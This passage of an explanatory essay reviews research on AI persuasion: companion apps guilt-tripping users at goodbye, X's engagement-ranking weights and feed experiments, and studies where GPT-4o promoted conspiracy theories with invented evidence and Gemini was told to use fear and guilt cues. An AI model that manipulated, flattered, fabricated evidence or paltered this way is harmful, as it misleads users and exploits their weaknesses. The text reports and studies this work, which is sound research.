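Advertising would make such drift more likely. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for two hours, and the longer use costs the company more to serve. A chatbot funded by ads earns more the longer people talk, because each exchange is another chance to show one. (Even subscription apps want people to return, so they have a milder form of the same incentive.)

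Keeping ads out of a model's answers doesn't remove the incentive to keep people using it. If a company chooses between two versions of a model by comparing usage or revenue, it will tend to pick the one that holds people longer, even if neither version mentions a product. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to optimize for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, which addresses this problem. But only OpenAI can see which measurements it uses to decide what to launch, so outsiders can't check whether it follows through.

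### Guilt and flattery without a lie

Most of the goodbye tactics contain no false statement. "You're leaving already?" is a question, and a promise to say one more thing is true if the chatbot then says it. "I need you" is a more doubtful claim for an AI to make, but the speaker is a fictional character the user may have asked for. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so they might not apply to role-play. Flattery is no easier to identify as false, because "what a thoughtful question" is an opinion.

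A rule against false statements therefore misses much of what companion apps do. Norms about how an AI may influence people do cover it. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation to include exploiting a cognitive bias, even when nothing false is said. Anthropic lets Claude appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which rules out guilt-tripping a user at bedtime. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also avoid flattery and not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

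Rules against emotional pressure are harder to enforce than rules against lying. A monitor can check a claim about a booking against the booking system, but it has to judge from context whether "I'll miss you" is warmth or pressure. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the filter caught the lies but missed the attempts to steer users.

A norm for the model also doesn't bind the app built around it. In the Jessie experiments, GPT-4 ran the conversation, but the researchers wrote the manipulative line into the app. A companion-app company could do the same with any hosted model.

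### Companion use and loneliness

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had an AI companion. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest. But about 93% of everyone surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship.

The survey can't show whether companions make people lonely. Lonely people may seek out companions, companions may crowd out friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and companion use. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a research roundup on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults that found an effect in both directions. It also cites experiments in which one short session with a companion eased loneliness about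 as much as talking to a person. Both findings can be true if the comfort is brief and regular use replaces other company.

The best causal evidence concerns general assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became somewhat less lonely and met more people in person, and the drop in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

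Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, not company. Without it, they asked other people for help. This suggests that a chatbot can increase loneliness without manipulating anyone, just by being more convenient than a colleague. Higher loneliness among companion users is therefore poor evidence that their apps manipulate them. The goodbye experiments are much better evidence. Neither kind of study measured whether companions change what people believe about public questions.

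### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the company had settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters.

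The app will probably keep running after the company is gone. An acquisition vehicle backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, won the platform at auction in early December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, puts the bid at more than $32 million and says the platform will keep operating. Disney won a license to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sale still needs court approval, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hearing dates as December 7 and 8.

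Forty-two state attorneys general have tried to block the sale because of the chat logs. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says it will not transfer minors' accounts and data.

The logs matter for manipulation as well as for privacy. Building a reward model like Chai's requires a large record of how people responded to each reply, and these logs appear to be one. A model trained on them could learn what keeps people talking. It would learn less about what changes their minds, because the logs don't include surveys of users' opinions before and after their conversations.

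### Laws in California, New York and China

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. In September 2026 the state enacted further laws under which chatbot developers will have to examine how their models could harm children, document what they did to remove those dangers, and let an outside auditor check their work (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The package also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

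New York's law comes closest to banning the goodbye tactics. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It restricts 12 categories of companion features for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions and flattery among them, and cites the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that feign sadness to make young users feel guilty and stay longer. The state attorney general can sue violators, and penalties can include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data.

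The law can also reach general-purpose assistants. Providers must check users' ages, and Brinsa reads the law as requiring the child's version for anyone who hasn't proved they are an adult. If that reading holds, some adults will get the same protection by default. But the people Jessie kept talking were adults, and an adult who passes the check can still get a companion that begs them not to leave.

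In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules requiring companion services to give users, including adults, an easy way to exit, to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use.

All these laws depend on a company that runs the service and can be made to change it. They do little about a companion that someone runs at home on an open-weight model, although in that case no company profits from longer conversations.

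## Recommender feeds that select what others say

Unlike companion apps, which generate the words that keep people talking, a social media feed chooses which of other people's posts each user sees and in what order. This still gives it a lot of influence over public debate. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of US adults called social media their main source of news.

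### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Most big platforms order posts by engagement optimization, and X (formerly Twitter) is the best-documented example. It first published its code and ranking formula in 2023. On August 13, 2026 it released a much fuller version with its working weights, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, X builds its "For You" feed roughly as follows:

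1. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as how likely this user is to like, reply to or report it.
3. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. X adjusts the totals. It multiplies a stranger's post by 0.75, for instance, and marks down an author's second and later posts.
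5. The 50 best posts go through final checks, and the user sees 35.

In August, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular user will take that action, not the number of people who have taken it, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to have any effect.

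None of the signals in the walkthrough measures whether a post is accurate. Suppose X is choosing between two posts about a city's budget. One correctly explains that library spending will fall by 2%. The other says the council hates children and is shutting every library. The probabilities below are invented, the weights are X's, and the example leaves out all other predictions.

| Action | Weight | Accurate post: probability | Points | Inflammatory post: probability | Points |
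|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| Total | | | 0.077 | | 0.150 |

The inflammatory post scores almost twice as high as the accurate one, although the user is less likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. It would still score higher, at 0.11, if it came from a stranger. Its lead comes entirely from replies, many of which may be objections. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the accurate post would score 0.03 and the inflammatory post −0.03. The accurate post would also score higher if the chance of a report on the inflammatory post slightly more than doubled, so the result depends on the predictions as well as the weights.

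The imbalance used to be larger. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. But outsiders can't work out which posts X amplifies from the weights alone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the predictions come from models trained on users' behavior, which X can't release without violating their privacy. Researchers have to look at people's feeds to find out what the ranking does.

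### A system that makes no claims

X doesn't itself make the claims in either post about the libraries. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules against lying apply to a model's own statements, and a ranking system doesn't make any. If a post is false, its author made the false claim and may sincerely believe it.

Of the practices those rules cover, paltering is the closest to what a feed does, since both involve selecting and arranging statements. But someone who palters intends to mislead. X's formula picks posts that the user will probably respond to, whatever impression they leave. A user may conclude that everyone in the other party is furious, even though nobody tried to convince them of it.

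A strict honesty rule for every author wouldn't stop a feed from misleading people. A hundred true reports of plane crashes would badly mislead them about the safety of flying. A rule for feeds would have to govern what the ranking rewards. The ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses could in principle do that, just as it covers guilt-tripping by companion apps.

### What engagement ranking adds

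*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. The study compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for them with the newest tweets from the accounts they followed. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed before the user could see them. The users then rated those and the ten newest tweets in random order.

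The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the ranked tweets made people feel somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17) and very slightly better about their own side (0.08).

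Users said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking.

The audit has some weaknesses. It captured each feed only once, and the feelings participants reported right after reading a tweet may have faded within hours. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall.

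Replies may be part of the reason feeds show people posts they don't want. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured how much importance each user gave to 19 basic values, such as tolerance, and which values the posts in their feeds expressed. X was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, but that people engaged with posts that went against their values mainly when replying.

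The pattern was stronger for Democrats, possibly because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue with it more. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has largely confirmed that they did, writing in August 2026 that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor".

Bier said X had fixed the problem the month before by boosting the reply predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows a smaller change: for original posts by people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it. The weight for replies to a stranger's infuriating post stays the same, so the fix works by ranking friends' posts higher relative to it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes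 ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that plenty of ragebait still appeared in its writer's feed afterward, though one person's feed is weak evidence.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

An audit can show what a ranking selects, but researchers have to change the feed to learn how it affects people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed X feeds without the company's cooperation during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feeds as they loaded.

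A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts that contained at least four of them, about 11% of what people saw. People used their feeds normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra flagged posts to other people's. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

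The first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports how people rated their feelings toward the other party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate these small shifts to about three years of change in American polarization. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported about five points less anger while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment detected no effect on emotions.

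Because the researchers chose which posts to move, these results show that hostile posts affect people, but not that X's own ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues tested that ranking in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some users had to switch feeds.

Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right on several issues. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithmic one were:

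- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

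Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those activists. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo those follows, so the chronological feed keeps delivering the activists' posts. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

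The asymmetry may also arise because people who had been using the chronological feed react differently from everyone else. Only 24% of participants had been using it, and X users have to choose it deliberately. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing.

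### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

For several years, the best evidence suggested that feed ranking barely affected political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. They reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. A related experiment altered how much people saw from like-minded sources, and polarization didn't change there either.

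The later findings contradict this less than it first appears, because the studies changed different things.

| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta studies, 2020 | Algorithm turned off | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Algorithm turned off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Algorithm turned on | Seven weeks | More conservative on several issues |
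| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About two points warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Milli and colleagues, 2023 | None (users rated tweets from both feeds) | One survey | Slightly worse feelings about the other side right after reading |

The Meta study turned the algorithm off, and the same change on X also had no effect. If following accounts makes the algorithm's influence last, turning it off should have little effect within a few months. It is unknown whether turning it on would have changed minds on Facebook, because nobody ran that experiment there and Meta's ranking in 2020 may have favored different content from X's.

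Whether a study finds an effect also depends on the outcome it measures. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are hard to shift in a few weeks, while opinions about current events are easier. Piccardi and colleagues did shift dislike, but they removed over 90% of the hostile posts from the top of people's feeds, a much more targeted change than switching to chronological order.

All these experiments may also have missed a larger effect because they changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, which gave the people who write posts no reason to behave differently. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, people might no longer benefit from posting infuriating things and would then post fewer of them.

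### Disliked posts and manipulated readers

People can dislike what a feed shows them without having been manipulated. Someone who replies to a false claim to correct it has made a sensible choice, but the ranking formula wrongly counts the reply as a reason to show them more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes much of the problem to this kind of error. The error makes the feed worse for the user but doesn't necessarily exploit a weakness.

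The strongest case for calling feed ranking manipulation concerns the user's choice to keep scrolling. The political tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit fit the theory that the ranking takes advantage of a reflex to respond to threats, against the user's better judgment. But people slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so the jokes and sports may have kept them scrolling; the audit didn't record which tweets did.

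A change in someone's opinions doesn't show that a feed manipulated them. The people who became more conservative in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had read posts that may have included good arguments. A chronological feed also influences people, through the accounts they follow.

It seems more useful to ask what the company knew. A platform that mistakes angry replies for interest has made a measurement error, but if it discovers the error and keeps the formula because anger is good for business, it is exploiting the anger. Bier says X knew that angry replies were spreading ragebait and changed the formula. Outsiders can't tell how long X had known, or whether it would have made the change if that had reduced the time people spent on the site.

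### Do honest speakers lose reach?

None of these studies rated accounts for honesty, so the evidence is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organizations were 58% less common in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. News outlets tend to have editors and publish corrections, though they still get things wrong and activists are often right. Entertainment took some of the space that news lost.

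*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) studied which accounts gained reach on Twitter shortly before it became X. Right-leaning accounts did well, probably because they posted more agitating content and got attention from the owner, Elon Musk, and not necessarily because of their politics. Accounts verified under the old system, such as those of businesses and government officials, got less exposure in the algorithmic feed than unverified or paying accounts.

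Ranking of this kind rewards provocation, whether or not it is honest. A true report that a city's water is contaminated will get plenty of furious replies. Honest speakers lose out when they have something dull to say or decline to inflame people. A bound speaker is in the second group, since its norms forbid it to exploit outrage. A campaign that posts measured text written by Claude competes with rivals who are free to post whatever makes people angriest.

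Speakers who stay calm may lose less reach than the library example suggests, though how much they lose is unclear. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

X also seems to be trying to reduce the rewards for the crudest tactics. Mick, a user who read the latest code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. For a post labeled as reply bait, "predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline". One switch isn't in the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty is active. The penalty also targets posts that fish for replies, so a post that just makes people furious may escape it.

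### Other ways to rank posts

Chronological order is the simplest alternative and brings back much of the news that X's algorithm removes. But it gives an advantage to whoever posts most often, and people use the platform less when their feed is chronological, so companies have little reason to make it the default.

A feed could instead follow users' considered preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated one by re-ranking about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People apparently don't mind hostility they agree with, even on reflection.

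The researchers found a partial remedy. When a user had rated two tweets equally, they favored the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. They had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for polite disagreement.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes asking people how they prioritize broad values and ranking posts by how well they match those priorities. This avoids asking about individual posts, but it could trap people among others who share their values. Epstein, who led the study of value mismatch on X, called that prospect "a very scary and dark reality".

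Bridging-based ranking is meant to keep authors from succeeding by pleasing one side of a divide and enraging the other. It rewards posts that people on both sides approve of. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans approve of one post, while 55% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans approve of another. With equal numbers in each party, the first post wins on average approval, 60% to 52.5%. If the platform instead scores each post by its approval in the less favorable party, the second wins, 50% to 25%.

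That would help honest speakers whom the current ranking penalizes for being calm. It wouldn't help someone posting a truth that one party hates, because that party could keep the post's score low however good the evidence was. Posts repeating a comfortable myth would score very high if both parties believed it.

A platform could also keep engagement ranking and demote only the most hostile posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did. They found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent, so this may cost a company little. But with 1,256 participants, they could easily have missed a drop of one or two percent, which would matter to a business that depends on advertising.

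Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University's news site that the extension only moved posts and didn't delete any, because of concerns about censorship. 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. A platform could instruct the language model to demote criticism of its owner in the same way, and most users probably wouldn't notice.

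## What a truthfulness rule costs a persuader

An accurate, calm post may reach fewer people than an inflammatory one, and lies may also be more convincing to the people who do listen. Researchers have measured the truth advantage by comparing arguments for true and false claims by speakers who may say whatever they like. They have also measured how much persuasiveness a truthfulness rule takes away, by comparing speakers who argue for the same claim, only one of whom may lie. Even if true claims have no advantage over false ones, a speaker could lose almost no persuasiveness by following the rule.

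### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which GPT-4o talked to 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and afterward the participant rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when GPT-4o argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the correct side.

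The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which FAR.AI had removed almost all safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but with an instruction that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it was on.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
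|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard safeguards, lying allowed | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard safeguards, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 |

(An earlier version of the paper gives 4.8 and 11.2 for the last row.)

When the model could lie, the truth had no advantage on average. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, and was 99% confident after standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

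The accuracy rule cost the AI with the false case about seven of its 12 points. The AI with the true case lost about two, which is statistically indistinguishable from nothing, although the experiments could have missed a loss of a few points. An honest debunker was therefore about as persuasive as a promoter who was free to lie. (The researchers recruited the three groups separately, so comparisons between rows are a little less secure than comparisons within them.)

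In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. The promoter persuaded many people that the theory might be true, but the debunker more often persuaded someone to give it up.

A fourth experiment, which brought the total to 3,996 participants, found a clearer advantage for truth in what people would share. Participants wrote mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory made their posts much more accurate, while hearing the case for it had little effect. If this holds on real platforms, a private conversation with a dishonest AI may damage public debate less than the belief ratings suggest.

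### Refusals, fabrications and paltering

Some of the promoter's loss came from the conversations, about 15% of those under the accuracy rule, in which GPT-4o did not properly argue for the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In many of them, GPT-4o began on the assigned side, started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

If 15% of conversations lowered belief by about 14 points and the overall average was still a rise of 4.6, the other 85%, in which the model cooperated, must have raised belief by an average of about eight. So a little under half of the seven-point loss came from conversations that lowered belief, and the rest from weaker arguments. This split is rough, because the theories on which the model gave up may have been the hardest to defend.

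The arguments were weaker because the rule removed most of the model's fabrications. Standard GPT-4o made about a dozen checkable claims about the theory per conversation. When it was allowed to lie in support of a theory, 23% of these were clearly false, nearly three per conversation. Under the rule, the share fell to 6%, less than one per conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the share was already below 5% without the rule, so there was almost nothing to remove. Because the researchers changed only the prompt, the sharp fall also shows that the model could distinguish many of its false claims from its true ones.

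This seems to conflict with the UK political experiments, where telling Llama to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. But the instruction hardly changed Llama's accuracy. A stance on housing or immigration also usually has some real evidence behind it, whereas someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has much more need to invent things.

Paltering probably explains much of the remaining eight points. A model arguing that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't act alone in killing President Kennedy could truthfully say that a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that there was probably a conspiracy, but leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that a scientific panel later rejected. A fact-checker who checked only that statement would have to mark it true.

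Costello and colleagues found that the promoter remained persuasive even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations, where it raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. That fits the paltering explanation but doesn't prove it, because some theories involve more facts that look suspicious, and those theories may be easier both to promote accurately and to believe.

Models seem to palter, or mislead without saying anything false, mainly when they can't lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 3,563 conversations about science and logic questions. In most of them, a model argued for an assigned answer and was allowed to say false things. Models assigned a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of their conversations. Across all the conversations, only 1.4% contained misleading statements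 but no false ones. The coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about anything else they looked for. A developer that bans lying may therefore get more paltering, which is harder to detect.

The rule in the third experiment required the model to use every persuasive tool short of lying, so it didn't forbid paltering. Anthropic's rule for Claude does, and should in principle weaken a false case by more than seven points, but nobody has tested it.

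An instruction in a prompt is also a poor safeguard against someone who wants to mislead, because that person writes the prompt. Training the model to refuse is harder to get around. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, even though the prompt allowed lying, which is a big change from GPT-4o. It also looks better than GPT-5.1, which seldom refused such requests in FAR.AI's tests, but the two teams used different prompts and topics.

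### The promoter was more popular

People liked the AI better when it was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and said it had told them more that was new (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more when the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory. The difference was small, and in the second experiment it fell just short of statistical significance.

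Participants probably liked the promoter more because they had picked theories they half believed, and it told them they might be onto something while the debunker told them they were wrong. Invented evidence is also bound to be new to the listener. An honest speaker may therefore be less popular even if it is just as persuasive. This matters for developers that train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because the ratings would favor the promoter.

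The false beliefs were easy to undo. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice saying the AI might have misled them and talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft finished at 10%.

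The conditions for a correction were ideal, and a propagandist's audience gets none of them. The correction came within minutes and answered the exact claims the person had heard, and the researchers admitted to the deception. Even so, people who were misled and then corrected remained less skeptical than those who had only heard the case against the theory, whose belief fell by 12.1 points. Some of the false case may have stuck, though the comparison isn't clean because the second AI's task differed from the debunker's. We don't know how long the effect would have lasted without a correction, since the researchers corrected everyone immediately.

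### When being right helps

Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage, but only among people who were already fairly sure of their answer. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong.

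To isolate the advantage of arguing for the truth, the team looked at conversations where the advisor disagreed with the participant and the advisor's past accuracy couldn't reveal the answer. The models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. This gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

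Nearly all of this came from people who were confident and right. As people's confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the models' success at talking them out of their answer fell from 82% to 60% when the answer was correct, but only from 83% to 77% when it was wrong. Someone who is sure of the right answer probably knows something that helps them spot a bad argument.

This agrees with the conspiracy experiments better than it first appears, because the two teams used different scales. Jones and colleagues measured confidence from 0%, a pure guess between two answers, to 100%, certainty. Costello and colleagues measured belief on a scale where 50 means unsure and both 0 and 100 mean certain. A belief of 75 on the second scale is halfway from unsure to certain, or about 50% confidence on the first. The conspiracy experiments excluded everyone more certain than that, so they included only people in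 the range where Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage.

The tasks differ too, because a person can work through a logic puzzle and catch a mistake but can't check from a chat window whether a government document exists. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine, and models assigned to defend day five gave up in 54% of conversations because the arithmetic is so easy. Over all the questions, models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one in only one of 1,467 conversations.

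A test of the remaining case would have an AI promote conspiracy theories to people who firmly disbelieve them. The puzzle results suggest that it would do worse than it did with undecided people.

The truth advantage also depended on discussion. When participants got only a one-line hint naming an answer, true hints were no more persuasive than false ones. In conversations under the same conditions, the models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. This gives some support to the marketplace of ideas, since arguing seems to expose weak positions. But the protection is weakest when people don't know the subject, and those are the subjects they tend to ask chatbots about. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, since participants were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident in an answer.

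The advantage of true answers over false ones may be even smaller for more skilled persuaders. In the last experiment, some advisors were other participants, who succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. Its gap was smaller, as we would expect if a good enough arguer can make almost any answer sound right, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant.

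### A good record that nobody can see

Honest speakers might hope to make up for any disadvantage by earning a reputation. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving the assistant a track record. In one experiment, it argued for the right answer in all of its first four conversations with a participant, or for the wrong answer in all four. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the others never did. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against an answer the participant had gotten right. Participants' confidence in these answers averaged 95%. The table shows how often the assistant changed their minds.

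| Assistant's first four answers | Participants told the correct answers | Participants not told |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

About 3% would have switched by chance. With feedback, people learned to discount an assistant that kept getting things wrong. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them and the reliable one persuaded 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment with questions that participants felt unsure about, both assistants succeeded about 90% of the time without feedback. With feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong still succeeded 61% of the time on these questions.

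During the first four conversations, people without feedback resisted false answers much more often than true ones. But they didn't hold the falsehoods against the assistant afterward. They apparently trusted their own answers enough to keep them, but not enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

A bound speaker can therefore build a reputation for honesty only where its audience finds out who was right. Users of a navigation app find out daily. Advice about diet or savings may take years to prove wrong, and many political claims are never settled in a way both sides accept. A good reputation did help when feedback was available. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after being right half the time.

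The 48% figure may overstate how easily a bad assistant keeps its influence in daily life. The experiment's participants were students with no money at stake, and they had all five conversations in one sitting. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to notice that it is bad.

People also couldn't tell from feedback why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the assistant fail repeatedly thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been instructed to mislead them. A manipulative assistant that is caught lying can often pass for one that makes mistakes.

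### Whether manipulative cues add influence

Non-manipulation norms also rule out pressure such as guilt or false urgency, so a bound speaker would be at a second disadvantage if that pressure worked. Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements.

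Participants talked to one of two versions of Gemini or read one-sided information cards. Both versions had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to support a policy. The researchers told one version to pursue its goal with manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and making people doubt their own perception. They told the other version not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, but did not mention the cues.

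In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. This difference had little effect on the results. The table shows how many people who initially leaned the other way ended up on the side that the AI or the cards were promoting.

| Topic | Information cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
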